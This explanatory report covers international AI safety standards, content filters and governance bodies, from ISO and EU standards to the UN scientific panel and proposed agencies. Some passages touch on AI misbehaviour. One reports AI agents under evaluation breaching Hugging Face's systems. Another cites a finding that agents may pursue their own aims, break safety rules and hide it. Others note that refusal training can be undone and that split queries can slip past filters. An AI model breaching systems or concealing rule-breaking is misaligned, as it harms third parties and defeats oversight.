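# International safety standards and content filtering for frontier language models

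## What are safety standards and content filters, and why would countries coordinate on them?

A safety standard for artificial intelligence is a written, testable requirement for how a developer builds, tests, protects or releases a model. A content filter removes, blocks or flags material, either in the data a model learns from or in the messages between the model and its users. Governments, companies and researchers have discussed for several years whether countries should set common standards for the most capable language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and whether those standards should require filters. No worldwide body can yet force developers to comply with such standards.

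### How a language model reaches its users

A language model is a program that has learned to produce text by training on a very large body of it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations, divides the development of a model into stages. Developers first collect text, much of it from the internet, and clean it by removing duplicates and some harmful material. Then, in pre-training, they run tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Over billions or trillions of examples, the training algorithm responds to the model's mistakes by slightly adjusting the strengths of the connections inside the network, which are called weights. Regulators often measure the size of a training run by the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), or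 single arithmetical steps, that the chips perform.

The result is a base model, which has broad knowledge but makes a poor assistant. In post-training, people write sample answers and rate the model's answers, and the developer rewards the model for the answers that raters prefer. The developer then builds a product around the model. For example, ChatGPT combines several models with a chat interface, web access and content processing.

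A developer can release a model in two ways. It can keep the weights private and let people use the model through an app or a programming interface. Or it can publish the weights, which makes the model "open-weight", meaning that anyone can download it, run it on their own machines and alter it. The developer cannot recall copies once people have downloaded them.

Two definitions of "frontier" are in use, and they cover different models. The relative definition counts a model as frontier if it matches or exceeds the most advanced models of its time. Sixteen companies adopted it in the commitments they made at a 2024 summit in Seoul. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025), a memo on how companies manage risk, instead defines frontier AI as highly capable AI that could pose severe risks to public safety. A model that led the field in 2024 is no longer frontier in the relative sense, but it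 can still do whatever harm it could do then. Bengio and colleagues put the best open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed ones, so a rule that applies only to the leading models would soon stop covering abilities that anyone can download. The relative sense is still the more common one, and here a frontier language model means a general-purpose language model at or near the highest level of capability at a given time.

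### Standards, commitments, laws and treaties

In political debate "standards" can mean any of four instruments, and they differ in whom they bind.

A technical standard is a document published by a standards organisation, and following it is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. One example is ISO/IEC 42001, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). ISO describes it as the first international standard for an AI management system, meaning the procedures an organisation uses to find, assess and reduce the risks of the AI it builds or uses. The catalogue entry for the British edition, BSI's *Information technology. Artificial intelligence. Management system* (2023), describes the framework as certifiable, so an auditor can check an organisation against it. Certification covers the organisation's procedures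 and does not show that a particular model is safe. *AI Governance Needs ISO-like Interoperability Protocols, Not Just Laws* (Wasi, Islam and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about ISO 27001, an older standard for information security: it governs how a company manages itself, but a model may behave differently when given a prompt that nobody tried at certification time.

A voluntary commitment is a public promise by companies. The best-known example is the Seoul commitments of May 2024. According to AGORA's archive copy, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company promised to publish a safety framework and to name the thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable. A company that could not keep a model's risks below those thresholds would not develop or deploy the model. Each company sets its own thresholds, and the text contains no penalty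 for breaking the promise. More organisations had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's official page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

A law binds the companies it covers, with penalties for violations. The European Union's AI Act applies across its member states and classifies general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP as models "with systemic risk" (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025, *International Agreements on AI Safety*). Its heaviest fines reach €35 million or 7% of a company's global turnover.

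A treaty binds the states that ratify it, and they must then bring their own law and practice into line. The Council of Europe (2026), a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, announced that the EU had ratified the Council's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence on 15 May 2026. Albania signed a month later, bringing the number of signatories to 21. Signing normally only announces an intention, so that number overstates how many are bound. The Council of Europe calls the convention the first legally binding international treaty of its kind. Its purpose is to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, which is a much broader aim than testing frontier models.

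These instruments often work together. According to Wasi and colleagues, a law usually defines what is acceptable, and a technical standard specifies how a company shows that it complies. The EU's data protection law required companies to keep personal data secure, and ISO 27001 gave them a procedure for doing so. A standard can also become a de facto requirement without a treaty or a general statute. This happened in the United States with the software bill of materials, a machine-readable list of the components in a program, after a presidential order and government purchasing rules called for it. A company that declined to supply one would lose the government, a very large customer.

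### Where a filter can sit

Suppose that someone wants a model's help to make a dangerous pathogen. A developer has five places to intervene.

The developer can remove certain virology papers from the training data so that the model never learns the relevant details. In post-training, it can reward the model for refusing dangerous requests and train it to resist attempts to trick it. It can also screen inputs, usually with a separate program that checks each request before the model answers, and screen outputs in the same way to stop a harmful answer before the user sees it. Finally, it can monitor accounts across conversations. A person who splits one dangerous project into twenty innocent-looking questions may get past a filter that checks each question alone, but this broader monitoring might detect the pattern, and the developer can then close the account.

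Input filters, output filters and account monitoring are part of the service that the developer runs, so someone who downloads an open-weight model and runs it at home can leave out all three, however accurate they are. Only the effects of data filtering and refusal training remain in the downloaded weights, and Bengio and colleagues report that users can undo refusal training by training the model further. An international standard that required output filters would therefore bind a company selling access to a model, but it would not affect a downloaded copy of a similar model.

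### Severe harm and contested speech

The same filter can serve very different purposes. Severe-harm safeguards aim to stop a model from contributing to mass casualties or comparable damage. The dangers discussed most often are biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and loss of control, which Bengio and colleagues define as AI systems operating outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. The evidence for these dangers is uneven. Criminal groups and state-linked attackers already use general-purpose models in their cyber operations. Several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons. The case for preparing against loss of control has relied more on laboratory studies and theory.

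At the close of the Seoul summit, 27 nations agreed to develop shared thresholds for severe AI risks. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* lists help with building biological and chemical weapons among those risks. The signatories did not agree on the thresholds themselves at the summit, but they already shared the view that a novice should not have a chemical weapon.

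Speech moderation covers political content, misinformation, hate speech and similar material, and states disagree about the aim itself. One government may regard a sharp attack on its leaders as ordinary politics and another as a threat to order, so a common rule on political content would have to favor some governments' views over others'. Wasi and colleagues note that China requires filings and security assessments for systems that influence public opinion or social order. The United States has no comprehensive federal AI statute and relies on sectoral rules, state initiatives and voluntary guidance.

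More research would not settle how a model should answer contested moral questions. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a person who asks a chatbot how to weigh in on a family dispute over euthanasia for a comatose uncle. The developer can have the model decline such questions, give the median view of some sample of people, or adapt its answer to the individual user. None of these options can match everyone's preferences equally. Researchers who work on "pluralistic alignment", the attempt to build models that balance competing views, still have to decide whose views to include.

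Some content does not fit clearly into either category. Bengio and colleagues list influence and manipulation among the risks of malicious use, but a foreign campaign to deceive voters is both a security threat and a matter of political speech. A question about weaknesses in a country's defences against biological attack may come from a health official or from an attacker. Fraud and sexual images made without the subject's consent fit neither category well, since they do grave harm to individuals and few governments defend them. Filtering technology also works in largely the same way whatever it is used to block. A company that has built a classifier to catch weapons instructions can train another to catch criticism of a ruling party. Anyone who proposes mandatory filters for biosecurity therefore has to explain what would keep the mandate from expanding to other content.

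### The case for coordination

A country that regulates strictly gets limited protection if others do not. Its residents can reach a model hosted abroad, and an attacker abroad can use that model against its hospitals or power grid. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), an early survey of possible international bodies, concludes from this that national regulation may fail to manage the risks even within a country's own borders. Scholefield and colleagues add that checking whether developers keep to an agreement will probably take several governments, because the supply chain for AI chips is global.

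Competition is another argument for coordination. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI risks could reach civilisational scale, describes institutions that favour stronger safeguards but fear losing ground to faster-moving rivals. If every government reasons this way, all of them may end up with weaker rules than they would have chosen together. Developers might also move to the countries with the least strict rules. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) argues that harmonised rules would similarly leave no "safe havens" for AI agents (programs that act with little supervision) that pursue harmful ends.

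The fear that developers will relocate to avoid regulation is easy to overstate. The AI Act applies to foreign companies that serve the European market, so a developer that moved its headquarters would still have to comply or give up its European customers. The concern still applies to developers that do not need those customers, and to open weights, which cross borders without a sale. There is better evidence of competitive pressure between governments. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* noted in 2023 that people were already using arguments about national competitiveness to oppose AI regulation.

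Conflicting rules also cost money. Wasi and colleagues point out that if one jurisdiction classes a system as low risk and another classes it as high risk, the developer pays for two assessments and two sets of documents. A large company can absorb the expense, but a small one may stay out of the second market, leaving customers there without the product. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) proposes mutual recognition, under which one country accepts another's assessment instead of repeating it. This requires less agreement than a single set of global rules. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) describes a similarly limited commitment from the leaders of the G7 group of rich democracies, who promised in 2024 to make their approaches work together while accepting that the approaches would differ.

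*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) offers Boeing and Airbus as an example of competitors that collaborate on safety information and standards. Some safety work gives its owner little commercial advantage, and methods for evaluating risk may be of this kind. The comparison is imperfect because a detailed account of how to test a model for dangerous skills can reveal something about those skills, whereas aircraft makers do not usually learn how to build a better weapon by studying how a rival's aircraft fails.

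### The case against

An international standard might lock in the wrong practice. Governments that act early may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for proof may leave people unprotected, a problem Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". The tests a standard would rely on are also unsettled. Small changes to the wording of a prompt can alter a model's score considerably. In a 2024 statement cited by Scholefield and colleagues, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, said that evaluations could not yet certify a system as safe.

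The pace of AI development makes this worse. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, whom Scholefield and colleagues discuss, think that limits on training computation may need revision every couple of months. A draft treaty by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil would have states meet to revise its limit at least once a year, which is fast for diplomacy but still slow compared with AI development. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* favours scheduled reviews, and Wasi and colleagues favour versioned standards. Both would help, provided that a few reluctant governments could not block each new version. The objection therefore applies most strongly to writing particular tests or numbers into a treaty, and much less to a treaty that sets the aim and leaves the method to a body that can change it quickly.

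Another worry is that standards could favour incumbents. Large companies can afford to send experts to the committees that write standards, and those experts can steer the text towards tools their companies already own. Wasi and colleagues, who support common standards, concede that captured standards have become trade barriers before, and that costly compliance could shut out small firms and firms from the Global South. But they argue that the present patchwork also favours companies with big legal departments. The effect on competition therefore depends on how much a standard costs to meet and who has to meet it. Developing a leading model from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and a safety assessment would add modestly to that. The same assessment could make a project unaffordable for a ten-person company adapting an open-weight model to a minority language.

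The last objection is that international standards would spread one state's values to others. This objection is weak for a rule about nerve agents but strong for one about hate speech or misinformation, because somebody must write the definitions, and the countries with the most developers and experts would be well placed to do so. Technical choices can also carry cultural bias. Bengio and colleagues report such biases in the content moderation that data filtering draws on, and note that chatbots are more likely to act harmfully in languages that are scarce in their training data. Staying out of international talks does not guarantee that a country avoids other states' rules, since a company that wants European customers already has to follow European Union rules wherever it is based, and countries outside the Union had no vote on them.

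## Which international bodies already shape safety standards?

Governments that want a say in how companies build and test advanced AI can already take part in several international bodies. Most produce guidance, reports or voluntary standards. Only the European standards committees currently write texts that change a company's legal position, and their first such text for the AI Act covers procedures for high-risk uses of AI, not frontier language models specifically.

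### The summits and the network of institutes

The AI summits are the loosest of these arrangements. The UK held the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and Seoul, Paris and New Delhi followed in May 2024, February 2025 and February 2026. The host government decides whom to invite and what to discuss. The summits have no founding treaty or permanent secretariat, so they end in declarations that countries may decline to sign, as the United States and the United Kingdom did in Paris.

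The summits have mattered mainly for the work they started. The Seoul summit produced company commitments and a declaration in which ten countries and the EU promised to "promote the development and adoption of international standards", according to *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024). Governments at Seoul also proposed a network of AI safety institutes, which are government testing bodies like the UK's.

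That network began work in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, it changed its name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government press release that announced the change, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, names the UK as the new coordinator and lists ten members, not including China: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States.

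The new name, which drops the word "safety", describes the work fairly well. Members compare evaluation methods, have tested models together, and finished their first guidance document around a meeting in Seoul in July 2026. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), a post by the UK's AI Security Institute, summarises the guidance, which is for outside organisations that test models. Under the guidance, evaluators should first define what a test is for and choose benchmarks to match, then control the conditions that affect a score, such as the model's settings and the rules for marking its answers. The guidance also covers "capability elicitation", the effort an evaluator makes to get a model's best performance, for instance by improving the prompts. Two institutes that put different amounts of effort into this can report different abilities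 for the same model, and a shared safety threshold would then mean different things in different countries.

Individual members have written about problems that the guidance leaves open. Singapore's institute discusses how to test a whole product, not just the model inside it. Canada's institute argues for publishing as much as possible about an evaluation while withholding sensitive material, such as datasets on chemical and biological hazards or successful ways around a model's safeguards. France's institute advises evaluators with few resources to start by identifying the decision a test should inform. The network plans further guidance, particularly on AI agents.

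None of this is binding, but a country with a good draft ready can shape an international text well before anyone votes on it. NIST (2026), the standards agency that houses the US institute, said in February that the network's preliminary consensus reflected many of the institute's efforts, including a draft guide to automated benchmark tests. It added that the institute would continue to advocate for US interests in the network. According to AISI, the finished guidance builds most notably on a NIST publication.

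### Who writes technical standards

The main worldwide committee for AI standards is ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, a joint subcommittee of ISO and IEC, the two organisations that publish ISO/IEC 42001. One national standards body represents each country, and participating members have equal votes. In August 2024 the subcommittee had 39 participating and 26 observing members, and it had published 31 standards and was developing 35 more. Its members included Brazil, India, Rwanda and Saudi Arabia as well as the rich countries that dominate the institute network. In 2025 ISO and IEC added ISO/IEC 42005, on assessing an AI system's effects on people and society, and ISO/IEC 42006, on the auditors who certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001.

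Despite their wide membership, international standards bodies have produced little on frontier safety. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* found that they had concentrated on vocabulary and on AI in general, and had only recently turned to risk management. ISO and IEC respond to proposals from their members rather than setting their own agenda. They also fund their work partly by selling standards, so a small company or civil society group may have to buy a standard to find out what it requires.

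Two other candidates for this role both have weaknesses. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) also writes AI standards, but its participants come disproportionately from the United States. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, is more political. Critics say its weak procedures let through poor or politically motivated proposals, and several important participants, including some major US companies, have left.

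In Europe, the committee responsible for this work is JTC 21, a joint committee of the European Committee for Standardization (CEN) and the European Committee for Electrotechnical Standardization (CENELEC). iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a catalogue entry that reproduces part of a draft standard, lists the members of CEN and CENELEC as the national standards bodies of 34 countries. Seven of these countries are outside the EU, including Türkiye and the United Kingdom. Once CEN and CENELEC adopt a European standard, every member must make it a national standard without changing it.

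### From proposal to law

An ISO or IEC standard starts with a proposal, usually from a national body, and the committee's participating members vote on whether to take it up. Experts then write a working draft and revise it in response to the committee's comments. National bodies have twelve weeks to vote on an enquiry draft. If the text still needs technical changes, they have eight weeks to vote on a final draft. A draft passes if at least two thirds of the participating members who vote approve it and no more than a quarter of all votes are negative. The process usually takes about three years. Committees typically revise a standard every five years, although they may start sooner.

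Europe adds a legal step at the start and end of the standards process. The European Commission first requests a standard to support a particular law. After the standards bodies adopt the text, the Commission checks it against that law and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. The text then becomes a "harmonised standard" with a "presumption of conformity", which means authorities presume that a company following it meets the legal requirements it covers. A company may use another method, but must then show that the method satisfies the law.

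The first standard to complete this route for the AI Act was EN 18286, on quality management. Its dates show where the time goes:

| Step | Date |
|---|---|
| Commission requests AI standards | May 2023 |
| National bodies receive the enquiry draft | October 2025 |
| Formal vote closes | June 2026 |
| CEN and CENELEC adopt the standard | July 2026 |
| Commission cites it in the Official Journal | October 2026 |

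The process took about 41 months, about 29 of them before the enquiry draft was ready. Most of the delay came from getting experts to agree on a text, so shorter voting periods would have saved little. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026) lists some of the technical reasons. The same input to an AI system can produce different outputs, and the system's behaviour depends on the data used to build it. Committees writing AI standards have less settled measurements to refer to than a committee writing a standard for steel, which can specify a load and measure whether a beam bears it.

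The delay also affected the law. According to a timeline from the Council of the EU, the Commission first set a deadline of April 2025 and later moved it to August 2026. In April 2025, *EU standards bodies flag delays to work on AI Act* (Kroet, 2025) reported that the work would probably run into 2026. In October the standards bodies adopted a package of measures to speed it up, which CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls exceptional. The European Commission nevertheless gave the lack of harmonised standards as a reason for proposing changes to the AI Act. The amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026, days before the Act's requirements for high-risk systems were originally due to apply.

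Models change much faster than this. GPT-4 was two months old when the Commission made its request, and OpenAI had released GPT-5 before national bodies received the enquiry draft. In July 2026 the EU told other governments that frontier AI was reaching capabilities "unimaginable only a few months or even weeks ago", according to *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), published by the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS.

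EN 18286 partly avoids the problem because it regulates an organisation's procedures. The draft covers managing data, handling changes to a system, monitoring it after sale and reporting serious incidents, and these duties still apply when a new model comes out.

The standard EN 18286 supports the Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or law enforcement. A language model may be part of such a system, but its general abilities alone do not bring it under those rules. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) therefore goes too far, as regards frontier models, in claiming that the standard "changes everything". The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Commission has endorsed a separate code of practice for general-purpose models.

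The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, has asked the Commission how transparent and inclusive the process of writing AI standards is, and JTC 21 has set up a task group on inclusiveness. The concern is reasonable, since a committee of standards experts is deciding much of what a law will mean in practice. But wider participation would probably lengthen drafting, which is already the slowest stage.

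### Three roles for the institutes

The safety institutes have technical staff that most standards bodies lack. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* proposed three ways to use the institutes and rated each for responsiveness (how fast standards could be written and revised), legitimacy (how widely countries and other interested groups would accept the result) and expertise.

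| Model | Responsiveness | Legitimacy | Expertise | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories of the Seoul Declaration | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds, shared tests |
| The United States and China, perhaps with the other signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to incidents |
| All members of ISO/IEC SC 42 | Low | High | Low | Vocabulary, technical compatibility |

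Under the Seoul model, the institutes would write standards for their own countries and could later submit them to ISO and IEC. Most institutes would need a wider mandate and more staff. Under the US–China model, the two countries would use standards partly to build trust, but this would require strong political backing and overcoming American suspicion of China's role in standards bodies. The global model is the easiest to start because the committee already exists. Since each country has only one seat, an institute would advise its national standards body or send an expert to a working group.

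The paper treats the three as compatible and suggests that the institutes could keep the separate efforts consistent. Its ratings are informed judgements made before the network first met, so it is useful to check them against the record since then.

The network is the closest match to the Seoul model, although Kenya has joined and Germany and Italy have no separate seats. It produced its first guidance about 20 months after its founding, roughly half the time EN 18286 took. That supports the rating for speed, although guidance is easier to agree on than a standard with legal effect. The network has not produced the safety thresholds that, according to the paper, this group could best supply. The paper's prediction was that like-minded countries would agree on thresholds more easily, but the American institute's promise to advocate for national interests suggests that the members may be less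 like-minded than they looked in 2024. The network does not fit the US–China model because China is not a member.

### The OECD and the G7

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of 38 mostly rich countries, adopted AI principles in 2019. The G7 started its Hiroshima Process in 2023 and produced guiding principles and a code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. Scholefield and colleagues count this work among the international efforts that many researchers consider insufficient because they rely on voluntary commitments or broad principles.

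The OECD launched a reporting framework for the Hiroshima code in February 2025. Developers answer the same questions about how they identify risks, secure their systems, govern themselves and inform users, and the OECD publishes the answers. Twenty organisations took part in the first round, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The shared questions make companies easier to compare than if each published a safety document in its own format. But participation is voluntary, and the OECD does not inspect developers' systems to check their answers. A company may report that it tests for dangerous abilities, but an outsider would still need access to the model to find out how well it does so.

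### The United Nations

The UN handles the science and the politics of AI in separate bodies. In August 2025 the General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which has 40 experts from all regions, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which is for governments. The Panel must present its findings at every Dialogue. It first met in March 2026 and released a preliminary report on 1 July. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) lists seven areas that the report covers, from the science of AI to economics, security, human rights and child safety, so frontier safety is one concern among many. The Panel's co-chairs are the journalist Maria Ressa and Yoshua Bengio, who also leads the *International AI Safety Report*.

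The Panel can assess a single event quickly. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets. The Panel published an assessment on 21 September. According to the United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the Panel concluded that basic cybersecurity practices had been overlooked and that the way developers now train agents can leave the agents with aims of their own. Such agents may deliberately break safety rules and hide it. The Panel also concluded that the problem for governance is shifting from models to agents, whose failures could spread across borders, and it suggested adapting incident reporting and independent scrutiny from fields such as aviation and medicine. OpenAI has no duty to the Panel to carry out these recommendations.

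The Panel's authority therefore depends on whether governments trust it. Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that scientists need freedom from political influence to produce credible assessments, but governments will use an assessment only if it takes account of political realities. He points to climate change and biodiversity as fields where institutions have balanced these needs, and warns that institutions lose authority when they fail to do so.

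The first Global Dialogue, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, was the first meeting of all UN members devoted to governing AI. Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of 'catastrophic harm'* (2026) reported that companies, academics and civil society would also take part. The Dialogue did not set safety standards. In their summary, quoted in the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026), the co-chairs acknowledged that there was still no agreement on what AI governance should cover, what it should put first or which institutions it needs.

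The second Dialogue, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, has a more definite task. Its chairs, Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, must lead consultations among governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities. Those will feed into a UN review in September 2027 of its Global Digital Compact, a broader agreement on digital cooperation. Even if the consultations succeed, they will produce a list of shared priorities that another body would have to turn into testable requirements.

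### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe's convention is the only treaty among these instruments, and it does not yet bind anyone. The Dutch government's Treaty Database entry, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, lists 21 signatories but only one ratification, by the EU, and gives no date of entry into force. According to an encyclopedia entry, *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, the convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, including three from member states of the Council of Europe. The EU's ratification counts towards the five but not the three, because the EU is not a member state.

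Ten of the 21 signatories signed in 2025 or 2026, including Canada, Japan, Switzerland and Ukraine. The United States and the United Kingdom signed in September 2024, but China has not signed.

A country that ratifies the treaty may either apply its principles directly to AI companies or address the risks from private companies through "other appropriate measures". Norway has chosen to apply the principles directly, and Ukraine has chosen other measures. The EU will apply them to companies through the AI Act, so the treaty will probably add little for developers already under the Act. It could matter more in a country that has no such law, if that country ratified the treaty and chose demanding measures.

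### The bodies compared

| Body | Membership | Output | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI summits | Governments and others whom each host invites | Declarations and voluntary commitments | None |
| International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | Nine countries and the EU | Guidance on evaluation, joint tests | None |
| ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 | National standards bodies; 39 participating and 26 observing in August 2024 | International technical standards | Voluntary unless a law or contract requires them |
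| CEN-CENELEC JTC 21 | National standards bodies of 34 countries | European technical standards | Voluntary; presumption of conformity with EU law once the Commission cites them |
| OECD and G7 Hiroshima Process | 38 OECD countries; G7 members; developers that choose to report | Principles, a code of conduct, published company reports | None |
| UN Scientific Panel on AI | 40 independent experts | Scientific reports and briefs | None |
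| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | All UN members, with companies and civil society taking part | Discussions and a co-chairs' summary | None |
| Council of Europe Framework Convention | 21 signatories; the EU has ratified | Treaty duties on human rights, democracy and the rule of law | Will bind parties that ratify; not yet in force |

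## What kinds of new international body have researchers designed?

No existing international body can order a developer to stop training a model. Of the new bodies researchers have designed, the weakest would only report to governments on the science, and the strongest could prohibit a training run anywhere in the world.

*International Institutions for Advanced AI*, the 2023 survey by Lewis Ho and colleagues, groups the options into four models. *International AI Institutions* (Maas and Villalobos, 2023), a literature review from the Institute for Law and AI, covers 49 proposals and sorts them into seven types. The two schemes overlap as follows:

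| Type in the literature review | What the body could do | Match among the four models | Common precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific consensus-building | Assess the evidence | Commission on Frontier AI | The climate panel, IPCC |
| Political consensus-building | Host talks and set informal norms | None | G7, UN climate conferences |
| Coordination of policy and regulation | Write standards and help states apply them | Advanced AI Governance Organization | The civil aviation agency, ICAO |
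| Enforcement of standards or restrictions | Inspect, license or prohibit | Advanced AI Governance Organization, if it monitors compliance | The nuclear agency, IAEA |
| Stabilisation and emergency response | Give warning of incidents and coordinate the response | None | Financial Stability Board |
| International joint research | Run a shared laboratory | AI Safety Project | The physics laboratory CERN |
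| Distribution of benefits and access | Buy or build AI for countries that lack it | Frontier AI Collaborative | Gavi, which buys vaccines for poorer countries |

The four-model scheme puts standard-setting and enforcement in one organisation, while the literature review separates them. The separation is useful because a country might accept common standards but refuse to admit inspectors.

Researchers have made few proposals for emergency response. Maas and Villalobos suggest learning from the 1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, and *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* cites the same treaty as a precedent for cross-border reporting on high-risk models. The case for requiring such reports has looked stronger since OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face in the summer of 2026.

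### A panel to assess the science

The Commission on Frontier AI would be modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Governments nominate the IPCC's experts and fund its work through voluntary contributions. The experts assess published research and write a long report. Government representatives and scientists then agree on its summary line by line, and any change must be consistent with the full report. This process lets governments influence the wording but makes it hard for them to disown the findings.

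Research on the risks of advanced AI is much thinner than the climate research the IPCC assesses, and companies control access to much of the data on AI. According to *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, 234 scientists from 66 states drew on 14,000 papers to write a recent IPCC assessment. Maas and Villalobos also report an objection from the researcher Huw Roberts that almost two decades of international assessments preceded the IPCC, while AI has had no comparable preparation.

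Line-by-line approval is also slow. An early proposal by Kemp and colleagues would have an AI panel publish a full assessment every three years and shorter ones on urgent issues. The UN's Scientific Panel already works somewhat like this, since it assessed the Hugging Face breach within months. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* anticipated that AI might need nimbler panels of this kind, with less political authority than the IPCC.

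States have been more willing to grant scientific assessment than any of the other three powers. *Governing AI for Humanity*, the final report of a United Nations advisory body, proposed a scientific panel and a policy dialogue, and both now exist. It also discussed an international AI agency, but presented the idea as a question.

### An agency to set standards

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) shows how a standards agency can have influence without policing companies. Its member states pay assessed contributions and elect a council, which adopts standards by a two-thirds vote. National authorities apply the standards to their own airlines, and ICAO audits the national authorities. A state may declare that its practice differs from a standard, but other states can refuse flights from countries whose oversight is inadequate.

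In 2023 Robert Trager and colleagues proposed an International AI Organization that would certify countries and have them restrict AI trade with uncertified ones. Domestic regulators would carry out the inspections, so fewer industrial secrets would leave the country. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), Belfield prefers an agency that would monitor individual firms and data centres, though he sees the two designs as points on a spectrum.

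Aviation is easier to regulate than AI in some ways. Authorities can ground an aircraft when it lands at an airport, but a user can download an open-weight model without passing any such checkpoint. Aircraft also stay in service for decades, so a standard that takes three years to write still applies to many of them. An AI agency would have to keep revising its scope as frontier models advanced.

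Chesterman and Hall (2026), in *We can’t wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, an article published by the National University of Singapore, call for a blueprint for an International Artificial Intelligence Agency. The article describes the agency's tasks but does not provide the blueprint. The agency would maintain a global evidence base, support common standards for testing and incident reporting, help governments build regulatory capacity, and provide a trusted forum for sharing information about frontier risks. It would not license every model. It could begin as a coalition of willing states, scientific institutions, civil society groups and companies, and the existing network of AI institutes could do much of its technical work.

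The name recalls the International Atomic Energy Agency, but the agency's powers would be even weaker than ICAO's, because the article does not propose audits of states. Chesterman had earlier proposed a stricter agency of the same name. According to Maas and Villalobos, it would have drawn a "red line" at lethal autonomous weapons without meaningful human control and at systems that might prove uncontainable, with graduated enforcement. The newer version would be much easier to start, but a government that found a model dangerous could appeal only to the developer or the developer's own government.

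The article doesn't cover voting or funding, and the wider literature offers only scattered answers. Rumman Chowdhury proposes a body that AI companies would fund unconditionally and whose decisions would bind them. This would spare poor countries the cost, but a body that depends on company money might hesitate to halt a contributor's product. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* proposes that the UN, the World Bank and regional development banks set up funds for AI development in poorer countries, modelled on the Global Environment Facility. Official plans also leave questions of voting and funding open. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (2026) found in June that the planned organisation had a name, a host city and a statement of purpose, but had not yet settled who would fund it or make its decisions.

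### A shared laboratory

The AI Safety Project would bring leading researchers together, give them large computing resources, and have them study how to make advanced models reliable and hard to misuse. It would obtain the models through agreements with developers. Its main precedent is CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. CERN's member states contribute roughly in proportion to national income, and each has one vote on the council. The AI Safety Project could include companies and civil society as well as states, because they have much of the expertise.

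A joint laboratory that trained its own frontier models would have to compete with private companies, whereas CERN had no corporate rival building a bigger collider. Belfield calculates that a frontier training run in 2030 could use 2×10^29 FLOP and five gigawatts of power, after cumulative investments of hundreds of billions of dollars. The laboratory would need money on that scale. One that borrowed companies' models would cost far less but would depend on those companies' goodwill. It might also draw safety researchers away from the companies, where they can influence models during development.

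Secrecy is another difficulty. CERN publishes its results, and some advocates of a "CERN for AI" want to keep that openness. The German researcher Philipp Slusallek proposed a laboratory where data and knowledge would flow freely, and the open-source group LAION proposed a public facility with at least 100,000 advanced chips. Andrea Miotti's Multilateral AGI Consortium, or MAGIC, is nearly the opposite. It would be the only facility allowed to develop the most advanced AI, and it would release breakthroughs only after showing that they were safe. A moratorium would bar everyone else from developing AI using more than a set amount of computation.

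MAGIC has more in common with the Baruch Plan than with CERN. The United States proposed that plan to the UN in 1946, and it would have given an international authority control of the raw materials for nuclear weapons and a monopoly on dangerous nuclear work. An open laboratory and a monopoly need different staff, security and law, and a government that says it supports a "CERN for AI" could mean either.

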